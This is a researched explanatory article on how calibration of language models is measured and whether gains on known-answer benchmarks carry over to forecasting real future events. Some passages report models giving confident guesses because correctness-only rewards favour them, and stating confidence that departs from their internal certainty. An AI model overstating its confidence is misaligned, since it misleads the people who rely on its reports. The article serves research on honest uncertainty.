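# Do benchmark calibration gains carry over to forecasting real future events?

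## What is calibration, and how is it measured?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they cover. Meteorologists worked on the problem first, and psychologists later took it up to study how well people know the limits of their own knowledge. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed both literatures in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated. In most other experiments people were overconfident. When they gave statements an 80% chance of being true, clearly fewer than 80% of those statements were true.

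Researchers now ask the same thing about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the testing uses known-answer benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions whose answers existed when the model was built. In SimpleQA, for example, the model answers short factual questions and gives a probability that each answer is right, which the tester can check at once. But people often want a model's probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, such as an election, a merger or a ceasefire, and researchers disagree about whether good calibration on factual questions carries over to them. Understanding the disagreement requires a little statistics, most of which was developed for forecasting rain.

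### Comparing probabilities with frequencies

One forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. The tester therefore collects many forecasts, sorts them into bins of similar probability (everything between 60% and 70%, say), and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of events that happened. A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many forecasts each bin holds, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out. A point far from the diagonal may therefore rest on a handful of cases.

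Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |fₖ − pₖ|

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ the number in bin k, pₖ the average stated probability in that bin and fₖ the share of its events that happened. An ECE of 0.04 means that stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies by four percentage points on average. The result depends on how the forecasts are binned. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten for the same confidence signal.

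### Scoring the forecasts themselves

The most common score in forecasting is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

BS = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where oᵢ is 1 if event i happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau. His version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it gives twice the modern figure, which is worth remembering when reading older papers.

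Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not play. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. The expected Brier score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. Honesty is the best policy, and the only best one. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper; a rule is merely proper if honesty is among the best policies but some other report may do as well. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also strictly proper and punishes confident mistakes much harder. Accuracy, the share of events that land on the side of 50% the forecaster favoured, is not strictly proper: 51% and 99% count the same.

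A Brier score means little without something to hold it against. The usual yardstick is the base rate, the share of comparable questions that resolve yes (resolution is the moment when someone settles the question and the forecasts can be scored). The Brier skill score measures the improvement over a forecaster who gives the base rate every time:

BSS = 1 − BS / BS(base rate)

A skill score of 0 means no better than the base rate, and 1 means perfect. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) shows why the comparison with the base rate is needed. It tested four Claude models, without letting them search for information, on questions from the betting site Polymarket that had resolved after the period their training data were meant to cover. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216, so the models beat it by much less than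 they beat 0.25. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though the gain from gaming them shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

### Calibrated and useless, miscalibrated and useful

Two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 40 resolve yes. Forecaster A gives a probability of 40% every time. Forecaster B gives 80% on 40 questions, of which 28 resolve yes, and 20% on the other 60, of which 12 resolve yes.

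A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. B's 20% forecasts are exactly right, but the events it called 80% likely happened only 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. B nevertheless has the better Brier score, 0.184 against A's 0.24 (lower is better). B is also more useful for deciding which events to prepare for. Of the 40 events B rated most likely, 28 happened. A's forecasts give no reason to choose one event over another, and 40 picked at random would include only about 16 that happened.

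B is better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate this ability from calibration. If b is the base rate,

BS = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)²

discrimination = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
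|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.04 |
| Calibration error (squared) | 0 | 0.004 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.06 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.184 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.23 |

On the reliability diagram, calibration error is the squared distance of the points from the diagonal, and discrimination is their squared distance from a horizontal line at the base rate. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains both terms without geometry. If each of B's probabilities is replaced by the observed frequency of the event at that probability, so that 80% becomes 70%, B's score falls from 0.184 to 0.180. The 0.004 drop is the calibration error, and the difference between 0.180 and A's score of 0.24 is the discrimination. Siegert also warns that the three terms don't add up exactly to the Brier score when a bin contains different probabilities.

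Murphy called the calibration term "reliability" and the discrimination term "resolution", though "resolution" also means settling a question. Newer work such as *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) uses the plainer names. Murphy's discrimination term measures how well a forecaster separates events that happened from those that did not, regardless of which group got the higher probabilities. A forecaster who is certain and wrong every time therefore gets the highest possible value, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. A common alternative that does depend on direction is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. A gets 0.5, the value for guessing, and B gets 0.75.

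The contrast between A and B also appears in real models. Ghosh and colleagues tested small Qwen2.5 models on 842 factual and mathematical questions, comparing the confidence the models stated in words, converted to probabilities, with the level of agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but it had only half the discrimination and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). It looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much as A does.

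*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also shows, using a papal conclave, that a forecast can become more useful while its calibration gets worse. A forecast that gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. One that gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5% each is less well calibrated if a front-runner wins, but it is more useful. A report that a model's ECE has fallen is therefore incomplete without a measure of discrimination or the Brier score.

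The uncertainty term causes a different problem because it depends only on the questions. It peaks at 0.25 when half of them resolve yes and approaches zero when almost none do, so nearly every forecaster gets a low Brier score on a set full of unlikely events. In a mixed set, the questions with base rates near 50% affect the average most. For a set with 50 questions at a 50% base rate and 50 at 5%, Paleka and colleagues calculate that perfect foresight on all the rare events lowers the average only to about 0.125, while a moderate improvement on the 50% questions alone lowers it to about 0.10. Brier scores from different question sets are therefore not comparable, and a good deal of confusion about AI forecasting comes from comparing them.

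B's result could also be due to chance. Even if B's 80% forecasts were perfectly calibrated in the long run, 28 or fewer of 40 such events would happen about 9% of the time, so 40 forecasts are too few to conclude that B is overconfident.

### Two ways of asking for confidence

Lichtenstein and colleagues use a question about absinthe to show different ways of asking for a probability. A tester can ask someone whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and then ask how likely their answer is to be right. Or the tester can ask for the probability that absinthe is a precious stone. Known-answer benchmarks for language models mostly ask for the probability that the chosen answer is right, whereas forecasting questions ask for the probability that a stated event will happen.

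Calibration scores for a model's confidence in its own answers behave differently from scores for its event forecasts. When the probability is about the model's own answer, a "yes" means that the answer was right, so the base rate is the model's accuracy. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty term in that case might be called "knowledge". If a model says 80% on everything and its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, its ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.05, even though it is no better at judging its own answers. A model cannot improve its ECE this way on event forecasts, because knowing more does not change the share of events that happen.

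Converting the probability of "yes" into confidence in the likelier outcome can also hide errors. Suppose a forecaster says 60% on 50 questions, of which half happen, and 40% on another 50, of which 30% happen. Every forecast is ten points too high, and the ECE is 0.10. Expressed as confidence in the likelier outcome, all 100 forecasts become 60%. The forecaster is right on 25 of the first 50 and 35 of the rest, 60 in all, so the ECE is zero. The conversion has hidden a consistent bias towards "yes", which can be the main fault in event forecasts because most of the events people ask about may never happen.

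### Ignorance and chance

*The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a psychological study of calibration, opens with the question of whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. It describes the probability a person gives to an answer as confidence in their own knowledge. The lengths of the canals are already fixed, so all the uncertainty comes from the person's ignorance, and looking up the answer in a reference book removes it.

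Future events are also uncertain because some of what determines them has not happened yet. Whether a merger closes by June depends partly on facts that exist today, such as what the regulator's staff have concluded, and partly on decisions nobody has made yet. If an event has probability q given everything knowable now, the best expected Brier score any forecaster can achieve is q(1 − q). Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn against confusing how predictable a set of events is with how good the forecaster is.

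The same question can test either recall or reasoning, depending on when its answer became known. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the answer became known before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data should hold no information, the model may recall it. If the answer became known later, the model has to reason.

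Questions with known answers mostly test whether a model can recognize which questions it can answer correctly. Questions about future events test that too, but they also test how well it estimates how often things happen. The two skills may well be related. But a model that has learned to detect when its sampled answers disagree has learned something about its memory, and it is not obvious why this should help it estimate how often governments with thin majorities fall. *Training for Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that people's gains from training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, which gives some reason for caution.

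### Recalibration

If a forecaster's errors follow a pattern, a formula fitted to past questions can correct its forecasts. The two standard formulas work on the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides z by one number T; a T above 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%. Platt scaling replaces z with a·z + b, so it can also shift all forecasts up or down. A temperature that corrects B's 80% forecasts to 70% also changes its 20% forecasts to 30%, although those were already calibrated. Platt scaling with a ≈ 0.81 and b ≈ −0.27 makes the same correction but leaves the 20% forecasts unchanged.

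As long as a is positive, neither formula changes the order of the forecasts, so recalibration cannot improve a model's ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. But it can greatly reduce ECE. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of one image-recognition network from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting a single temperature. They assumed that the fitting and test data came from the same distribution. Future questions may come from a different one, and a change in the base rate alone can require a new b.

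### Tournaments and markets

Most of the human forecasts that researchers compare with AI forecasts come from forecasting tournaments. Organisers publish questions with a deadline and exact resolution criteria, participants submit probabilities and may revise them, and the organisers score everyone once the outcomes are known. The Good Judgment Project, which won a large geopolitical tournament, also used its entry to run experiments; *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) describes its training course for forecasters. People with top records in such contests are called superforecasters. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but another strategy may give them a better chance of finishing first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who deliberately chose his answers to maximise his chance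 of winning.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if an event happens. A price of 63 cents implies a probability of roughly 63%, because anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying. Polymarket is a large real-money example. Li and colleagues argue that financial settlement forces the criteria for resolving questions to be precise, although Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or disputed ways. Markets are harder to beat than the base rate. *Foresight Arena* (2026) argues that if a market is efficient, its prices are already close to calibrated, so an AI forecaster can beat it only through better discrimination, and by enough to offset the forecaster's own calibration error.

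## How well calibrated are models on questions with known answers?

A benchmark calibration gain is a drop in calibration error on a benchmark with known answers, either from one model to its successor or between versions of the same model. Gains on the hardest benchmarks since 2024 have been large but uneven. Much of this improvement would have appeared even if models had not become better at judging their own answers.

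### From word probabilities to stated confidence

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models of different sizes multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter of each option. Larger models were better calibrated. They also did better when they had to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true.

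OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that a model can lose calibration during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. A likely reason is that the first stage of training scores a model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next piece of text, which is a strictly proper scoring rule, while post-training rewards whole responses that people like. The loss may be reversible, since Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting a single temperature largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human feedback.

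Both teams used the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next word. Companies often withhold these, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*, so most recent tests ask the model to write down a percentage. Models tend to do worse when measured this way. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a written percentage is just more generated text, and that models have learned how people express confidence, which is a poor guide to how often those people are right.

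### How large the gains have been

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its leaderboard gives each model's accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more and the result is never below the ECE for the same bins.

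GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions on *Humanity's Last Exam* correctly, according to Texas A&M (2026), and the leaderboard entry with that accuracy has a calibration error of 89 percentage points. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam answered 25% correctly and had an error of 50 points. By autumn 2026, when the leaderboard had moved to Scale Labs, the most accurate model answered 55% correctly and had an error of 39 points. The runner-up answered 46.5% correctly and had the lowest error on the leaderboard, at 20 points.

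For comparison, an imaginary model that answers every question with 92% confidence would have an error of 92 minus its accuracy. The model names in the middle rows come from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces part of the leaderboard as of May 2026.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Reported error | Error if it always said 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 68 |
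| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 46 |
| Runner-up, autumn 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 46 |
| Leader, autumn 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 37 |

Calibration error fell from 89 for GPT-4o to 39 for the current leader, about the same drop as the imaginary model that always gives 92% confidence would show. The leader's confidence may vary between questions, but its calibration error gives no evidence that it is better calibrated than the imaginary model. The runner-up's error does give such evidence, as do those of GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to a lesser degree. Rising accuracy will keep lowering calibration error. On HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80% right, and a model with that accuracy that always gave 92% confidence would have an error of only 12.

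The early errors also looked worse because the organisers accepted a question only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions where it says 90%. An exam drawn only from the other 10% will make it look wildly overconfident, even though its confidence is accurate across the full range of questions. The organisers did not filter the questions against newer models, which accounts for some of the improvement since then. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because some confident, correct answers are marked wrong. Wikipedia reports an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

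*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) compares calibration on SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions, using a smoothed version of ECE that does not depend on the choice of bins. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the Brier skill score relative to a constant forecast at the model's own accuracy.

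| Model | Right answers (%) | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44 | 0.098 | 0.84 | 0.178 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning) | 31 | 0.200 | 0.78 | 0.214 | 0.00 |
| Grok-4 | 49 | 0.307 | 0.66 | 0.327 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 0.451 | 0.56 | 0.436 | −0.76 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly but had the worst calibration. Its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

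ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant et al., July 2026) tested fifteen models, a newer set, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some need spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, some ask for a particular word from a well-known book, and some are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid corner on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models.

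ffrench-Constant and colleagues also tested one person, who had internet access and a minute per question, and who scored 0.105. They conclude that the best models can match or exceed a human on this kind of test. The Brier score, however, also rewards getting more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so saying 82.7% throughout would already have earned it 0.143. The person was right 70.5% of the time, for which the same trick earns 0.208. Measured against those baselines, the person's skill score is about 0.5 and Gemini's about 0.3. One volunteer is thin evidence about people in general, but this one had a much better idea of which answers were right.

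### When the gain comes from more right answers

A model's calibration on a benchmark can improve because it answers more questions correctly, because it was recalibrated on similar questions, or because its training rewarded it for reporting its confidence honestly. An improvement that comes from more correct answers is the easiest to mistake for the model having a better sense of which of its answers are right.

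Suppose two versions of a model both assign 95% confidence to every answer. The older version gets 60% of a benchmark right, and the newer one, which has learned more facts, gets 95% right. When both versions forecast future events, 65% of their forecasts are correct.

| | Right (%) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, benchmark | 60 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.51 |
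| Newer version, benchmark | 95 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Either version, future events | 65 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.32 | −0.40 |

Calibration on the benchmark has gone from very poor to perfect, but the model has learned nothing about its own uncertainty. Its ECE on future events is 0.30, the same as it would have been before. The Brier score doesn't reveal the problem either, since it improves from 0.36 to 0.05. Only the AUROC and the skill score show that the model has learned nothing.

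Knowing more facts cannot raise accuracy on future events the way it can on questions with known answers, because future events depend partly on chance. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy on a benchmark where it gets nearly every question right will therefore be overconfident about future events unless it can tell the two kinds of question apart.

Wu and colleagues gave models BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and asked for their confidence in each whole solution and in each claim within it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 54% of the solutions right, with a smoothed ECE of 0.43, and 89% of the individual claims right, with a smoothed ECE of 0.13. Its AUROC hardly differed, at 0.70 for solutions and 0.72 for claims. The same model on the same problems looks far better calibrated when it is graded on something easier to get right. Wu and colleagues attribute the frontier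 models' good calibration scores on claims to the models' accuracy, which they report was almost independent of stated confidence.

### Recalibration and honest-confidence training

Recalibration improves benchmark calibration without changing the model's answers. A formula fitted to the older version above would replace every 95% with 60% and bring the benchmark ECE to zero. On events that the model predicts correctly 65% of the time, the formula would reduce the ECE from 0.30 to 0.05. That improvement depends on accuracy staying close to the benchmark's 60%. If only 40% of the predictions were correct, the corrected ECE would be 0.20, and if 95% were correct, it would be 0.35 because the model would be underconfident. The correction carries over as far as the new questions resemble the old ones in difficulty. Like any recalibration, it also leaves the AUROC unchanged, here at 0.5. *Language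 Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* adds that even where a model's judgement of its own answers is informative on familiar material, it degrades when the material changes.

Training that rewards honest confidence changes the model itself, usually by adding a proper score of the stated probability to the reward for a right answer. Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics both with and without such a term, and their BeyondAIME results allow a rough separation of this source from extra right answers:

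| Version of Qwen3-4B | Right answers (%) | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29.1 | 0.632 | 0.72 |
| Trained on right or wrong only | 36.1 | 0.560 | 0.79 |
| Trained with a Brier reward | 39.5 | 0.177 | 0.90 |

Ordinary training raised accuracy by 7.0 percentage points and lowered the calibration error by 7.2, almost exactly the drop that the extra correct answers alone would produce if confidence stayed the same. With the Brier reward, accuracy rose by about ten points and the error fell by 45. The accuracy gain can explain at most about a quarter of that drop, and the higher AUROC confirms that the model's confidence had become better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. Because of that improvement, this source gives the best reason of the three to hope for a benefit outside the benchmark.

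### Why rewarding correctness favours confident guessing

Much current post-training has a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and rewards it for being right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so the model does best by always answering, even when it is very unlikely to be right. The reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model has no incentive to lower it from 95% to 60% when 60% would be accurate.

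Wu and colleagues describe a remedy, which they take from earlier theoretical work by Kalai and colleagues. Set a threshold t, keep 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75% a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average. A model that maximises this reward has to know roughly how likely it is to be right.

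Leaderboards that count only right answers put the same pressure on developers. For example, suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and ranks higher on accuracy, with about 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Deducting a point for each wrong answer would lower its score to about 28 and leave the first model's at 60.

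Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, so accuracy alone would show only the improvement. Its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error.

In the Qwen experiment, training with right-or-wrong rewards lowered the measured calibration error because accuracy rose. But under these rewards a confident mistake gets the same reward as a cautious one, and Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that such training can make calibration worse even while accuracy improves.

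### Memorised answers

A benchmark on the public internet may end up in a model's training data together with its answers. The model then recalls the correct answers with high confidence, so both its accuracy and its calibration improve.

Memorisation can also inflate measures of discrimination. Suppose a model has memorised half of a benchmark. It gives 95% confidence on those questions and is always right, and it gives 70% confidence on the rest and is right half the time. Across the whole benchmark, its ECE is 0.125 and its AUROC is 0.83, about the same as GPT-5's on SimpleQA. On the questions it hadn't memorised, its ECE is 0.20 and its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The higher overall AUROC comes entirely from the difference in confidence between memorised and new questions.

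ConfidenceBench uses only unpublished questions, the obvious defence against models having already seen them. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set, but Scale Labs does not publish results on it, so outsiders cannot check how much of a model's calibration on the public questions carries over to the private ones.

### Models that do know what they don't know

There is still evidence that the gains are real. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 had fewer right answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro but less than a quarter of the calibration error, so higher accuracy cannot explain its result. Its AUROC of 0.84 is also far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Memorisation might explain some of this, but it is a less convincing explanation of the ConfidenceBench results, because those questions were private. On that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence, and the share of its answers that were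 correct rose with its confidence.

The two models that got about 46% right on Humanity's Last Exam had very different calibration errors, 51 and 20. Something other than knowledge of the answers must account for the difference. The model with the lower error could still be giving about 66% confidence on every question, which would also produce an error of 20, and the leaderboard has no AUROC to rule that out.

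*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Before calibration, the model's average confidence was 93% when it was right and 84% when it was wrong, and only 24% of the answers it gave with at least 70% confidence were correct. After calibration, 78% of such answers were correct. The model was still overconfident in the 50% to 70% range, where only 38% of its answers were correct.

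Some evidence suggests that models have better information about whether their answers are right than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated internal signal of whether a model's answer would be right. The percentages the models stated followed a separate internal signal, almost unrelated to the first. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combined a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning, which cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE on a set of scientific claims from 0.235, for stated confidence, to 0.129. The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was in fact unsure about.

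## Are the same models calibrated about events after their training?

General-purpose models tend to be overconfident about events after their knowledge cutoffs. The size of the error depends on the kind of question and on how the tester interprets the number a model gives. The most alarming results come from a test called KalshiBench, but much of the alarm is probably due to a misreading.

### KalshiBench

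*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs. About 40% resolved yes, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right about 60% of the time. Each model received the question and its resolution criteria but no news. It had to answer yes or no, then rate from 0 to 100 its confidence that the answer was "yes".

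| Model | Right answers (%) | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3 | 0.120 | 0.227 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3 | 0.284 | 0.339 | −0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7 | 0.297 | 0.346 | −0.44 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1 | 0.298 | 0.347 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3 | 0.395 | 0.433 | −0.80 |

Nel concluded that all five models are overconfident and that only Claude does better than always forecasting the base rate. GPT-5.2 ran at its highest reasoning setting and had the largest calibration error, which Nel took as evidence that extended reasoning harms calibration. Nel puts GPT-5.2's accuracy at 33.7% when it gave 90% or more.

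### What the numbers meant

That last figure is odd. It would mean that GPT-5.2 was right 65% of the time overall but only a third of the time when it was nearly certain, so reversing its most confident answers would have made it more accurate. Nel's other tables suggest that the scoring misread the model's numbers. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet 299 of its 300 numbers were 50% or higher. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", the model answered "no" at least 230 times while rating "yes" at least as likely. It almost certainly reported confidence in its own answer instead. A "no" with 95% confidence then meant a 5% chance of "yes", but the scoring treated it as a 95% chance.

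Two details in the tables support reading the 33.7% as the share of those questions that resolved yes. Across all bins, the figures Nel labels as accuracy add up to 121 questions, which is the number that resolved yes, whereas GPT-5.2 answered 196 correctly. A separate table of confident mistakes shows that GPT-5.2 was wrong on 27.7% of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence, so it was right on about 72%. This reading is still an inference from published tables, and only the individual responses could confirm or refute it.

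The same count is possible for the other four models. A model that reports the probability of "yes" should give a number above 50% about as often as it answers "yes".

| Model | "Yes" answers | Numbers of 50% or more | Mean confidence (%) | Right answers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 73.7 | 64.3 | 9.4 |
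| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 79.4 | 67.1 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 69 | 299 | 80.1 | 65.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 81.7 | 65.7 | 16.0 |

Claude's numbers nearly match its answers, so it mostly followed the instruction. The other three apparently mixed the two meanings. At least 161 of DeepSeek's "no" answers came with a number of 50% or more, as did at least 141 of Kimi's and 108 of Qwen's.

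The mean confidence in the table, which Nel also reports, largely avoids the problem because it counts a number below 50% as confidence in the opposite outcome. A "no" with 10% and a "no" with 90% therefore both become 90% confidence. The ECE of a model's confidence in its own answers is at least as large as the gap between this mean and the model's accuracy. It can be larger because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others in the mean.

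All five models remain overconfident on this reading, and Claude remains the best calibrated. GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst, and its error looks closer to 15 points than 40. The finding about the base rate mostly disappears. Brier scores estimated from Nel's tables under this reading are about 0.22 for Claude and DeepSeek, 0.24 for Kimi, 0.25 for GPT-5.2 and 0.26 for Qwen, compared with 0.24 for a constant forecast at the base rate. The models therefore did about as well as the base rate, which is unimpressive but far better than Nel's skill score of −0.80 for GPT-5.2 suggests.

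The models were also only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Claude averaged 75% confidence on correct answers and 71% on incorrect ones. The difference was largest for DeepSeek, at seven points, and smallest for Qwen, at two.

Chance accounts for some of the remaining error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same 300 probabilities as Claude would still show an ECE of about 0.06. Claude's published ECE is 0.120, about twice that.

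### Numerical forecasts and the effect of reasoning

Nel suggests that a long chain of reasoning may accumulate arguments for a model's first guess. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, repeats the finding and attributes it to deliberation inflating confidence without adding evidence. After the re-reading, the three models that Nel describes as using enhanced or extended reasoning still have the largest gaps, 12 to 16 points compared with 5 and 9 for the other two. But the five models come from five companies and differ in many other ways, so varying the amount of reasoning within one model is more informative.

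*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested calibration on forecasts of quantities, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. Its 1,000 questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. For each, a model gave a range it was 90% sure would contain the true value. A calibrated model's ranges would contain the true value nine times in ten.

None of the eleven models came close, even with a tool for searching news articles from before September 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of true values inside its ranges, followed by GPT-5.4 at 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.6%. DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. Models did worst on large numbers. Most captured more than 80% of values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of values above 100,000. Some questions hardly required forecasting. One asked for the annual climate finance that rich countries had agreed to provide by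 2035, which they had settled in November 2024. Such questions should have raised the models' scores, so their ranges may be even worse for quantities that were not yet settled.

When Qin and Andriushchenko varied the reasoning effort, giving the models some background on each question but no search tool, more effort mostly helped:

| Model | Low effort (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
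| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1 | – | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.0 |

Reasoning effort has less effect on calibration when the answers are already known. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which included estimates of how common various health conditions are, found that more effort widened the models' ranges but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three effort settings on ConfidenceBench, their private set of multiple-choice questions, and its expected calibration error (ECE) stayed between 0.067 and 0.078. The controlled comparisons therefore show that more reasoning improves calibration slightly or not at all, and they don't support the claim that reasoning harms it.

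### Calibration by topic

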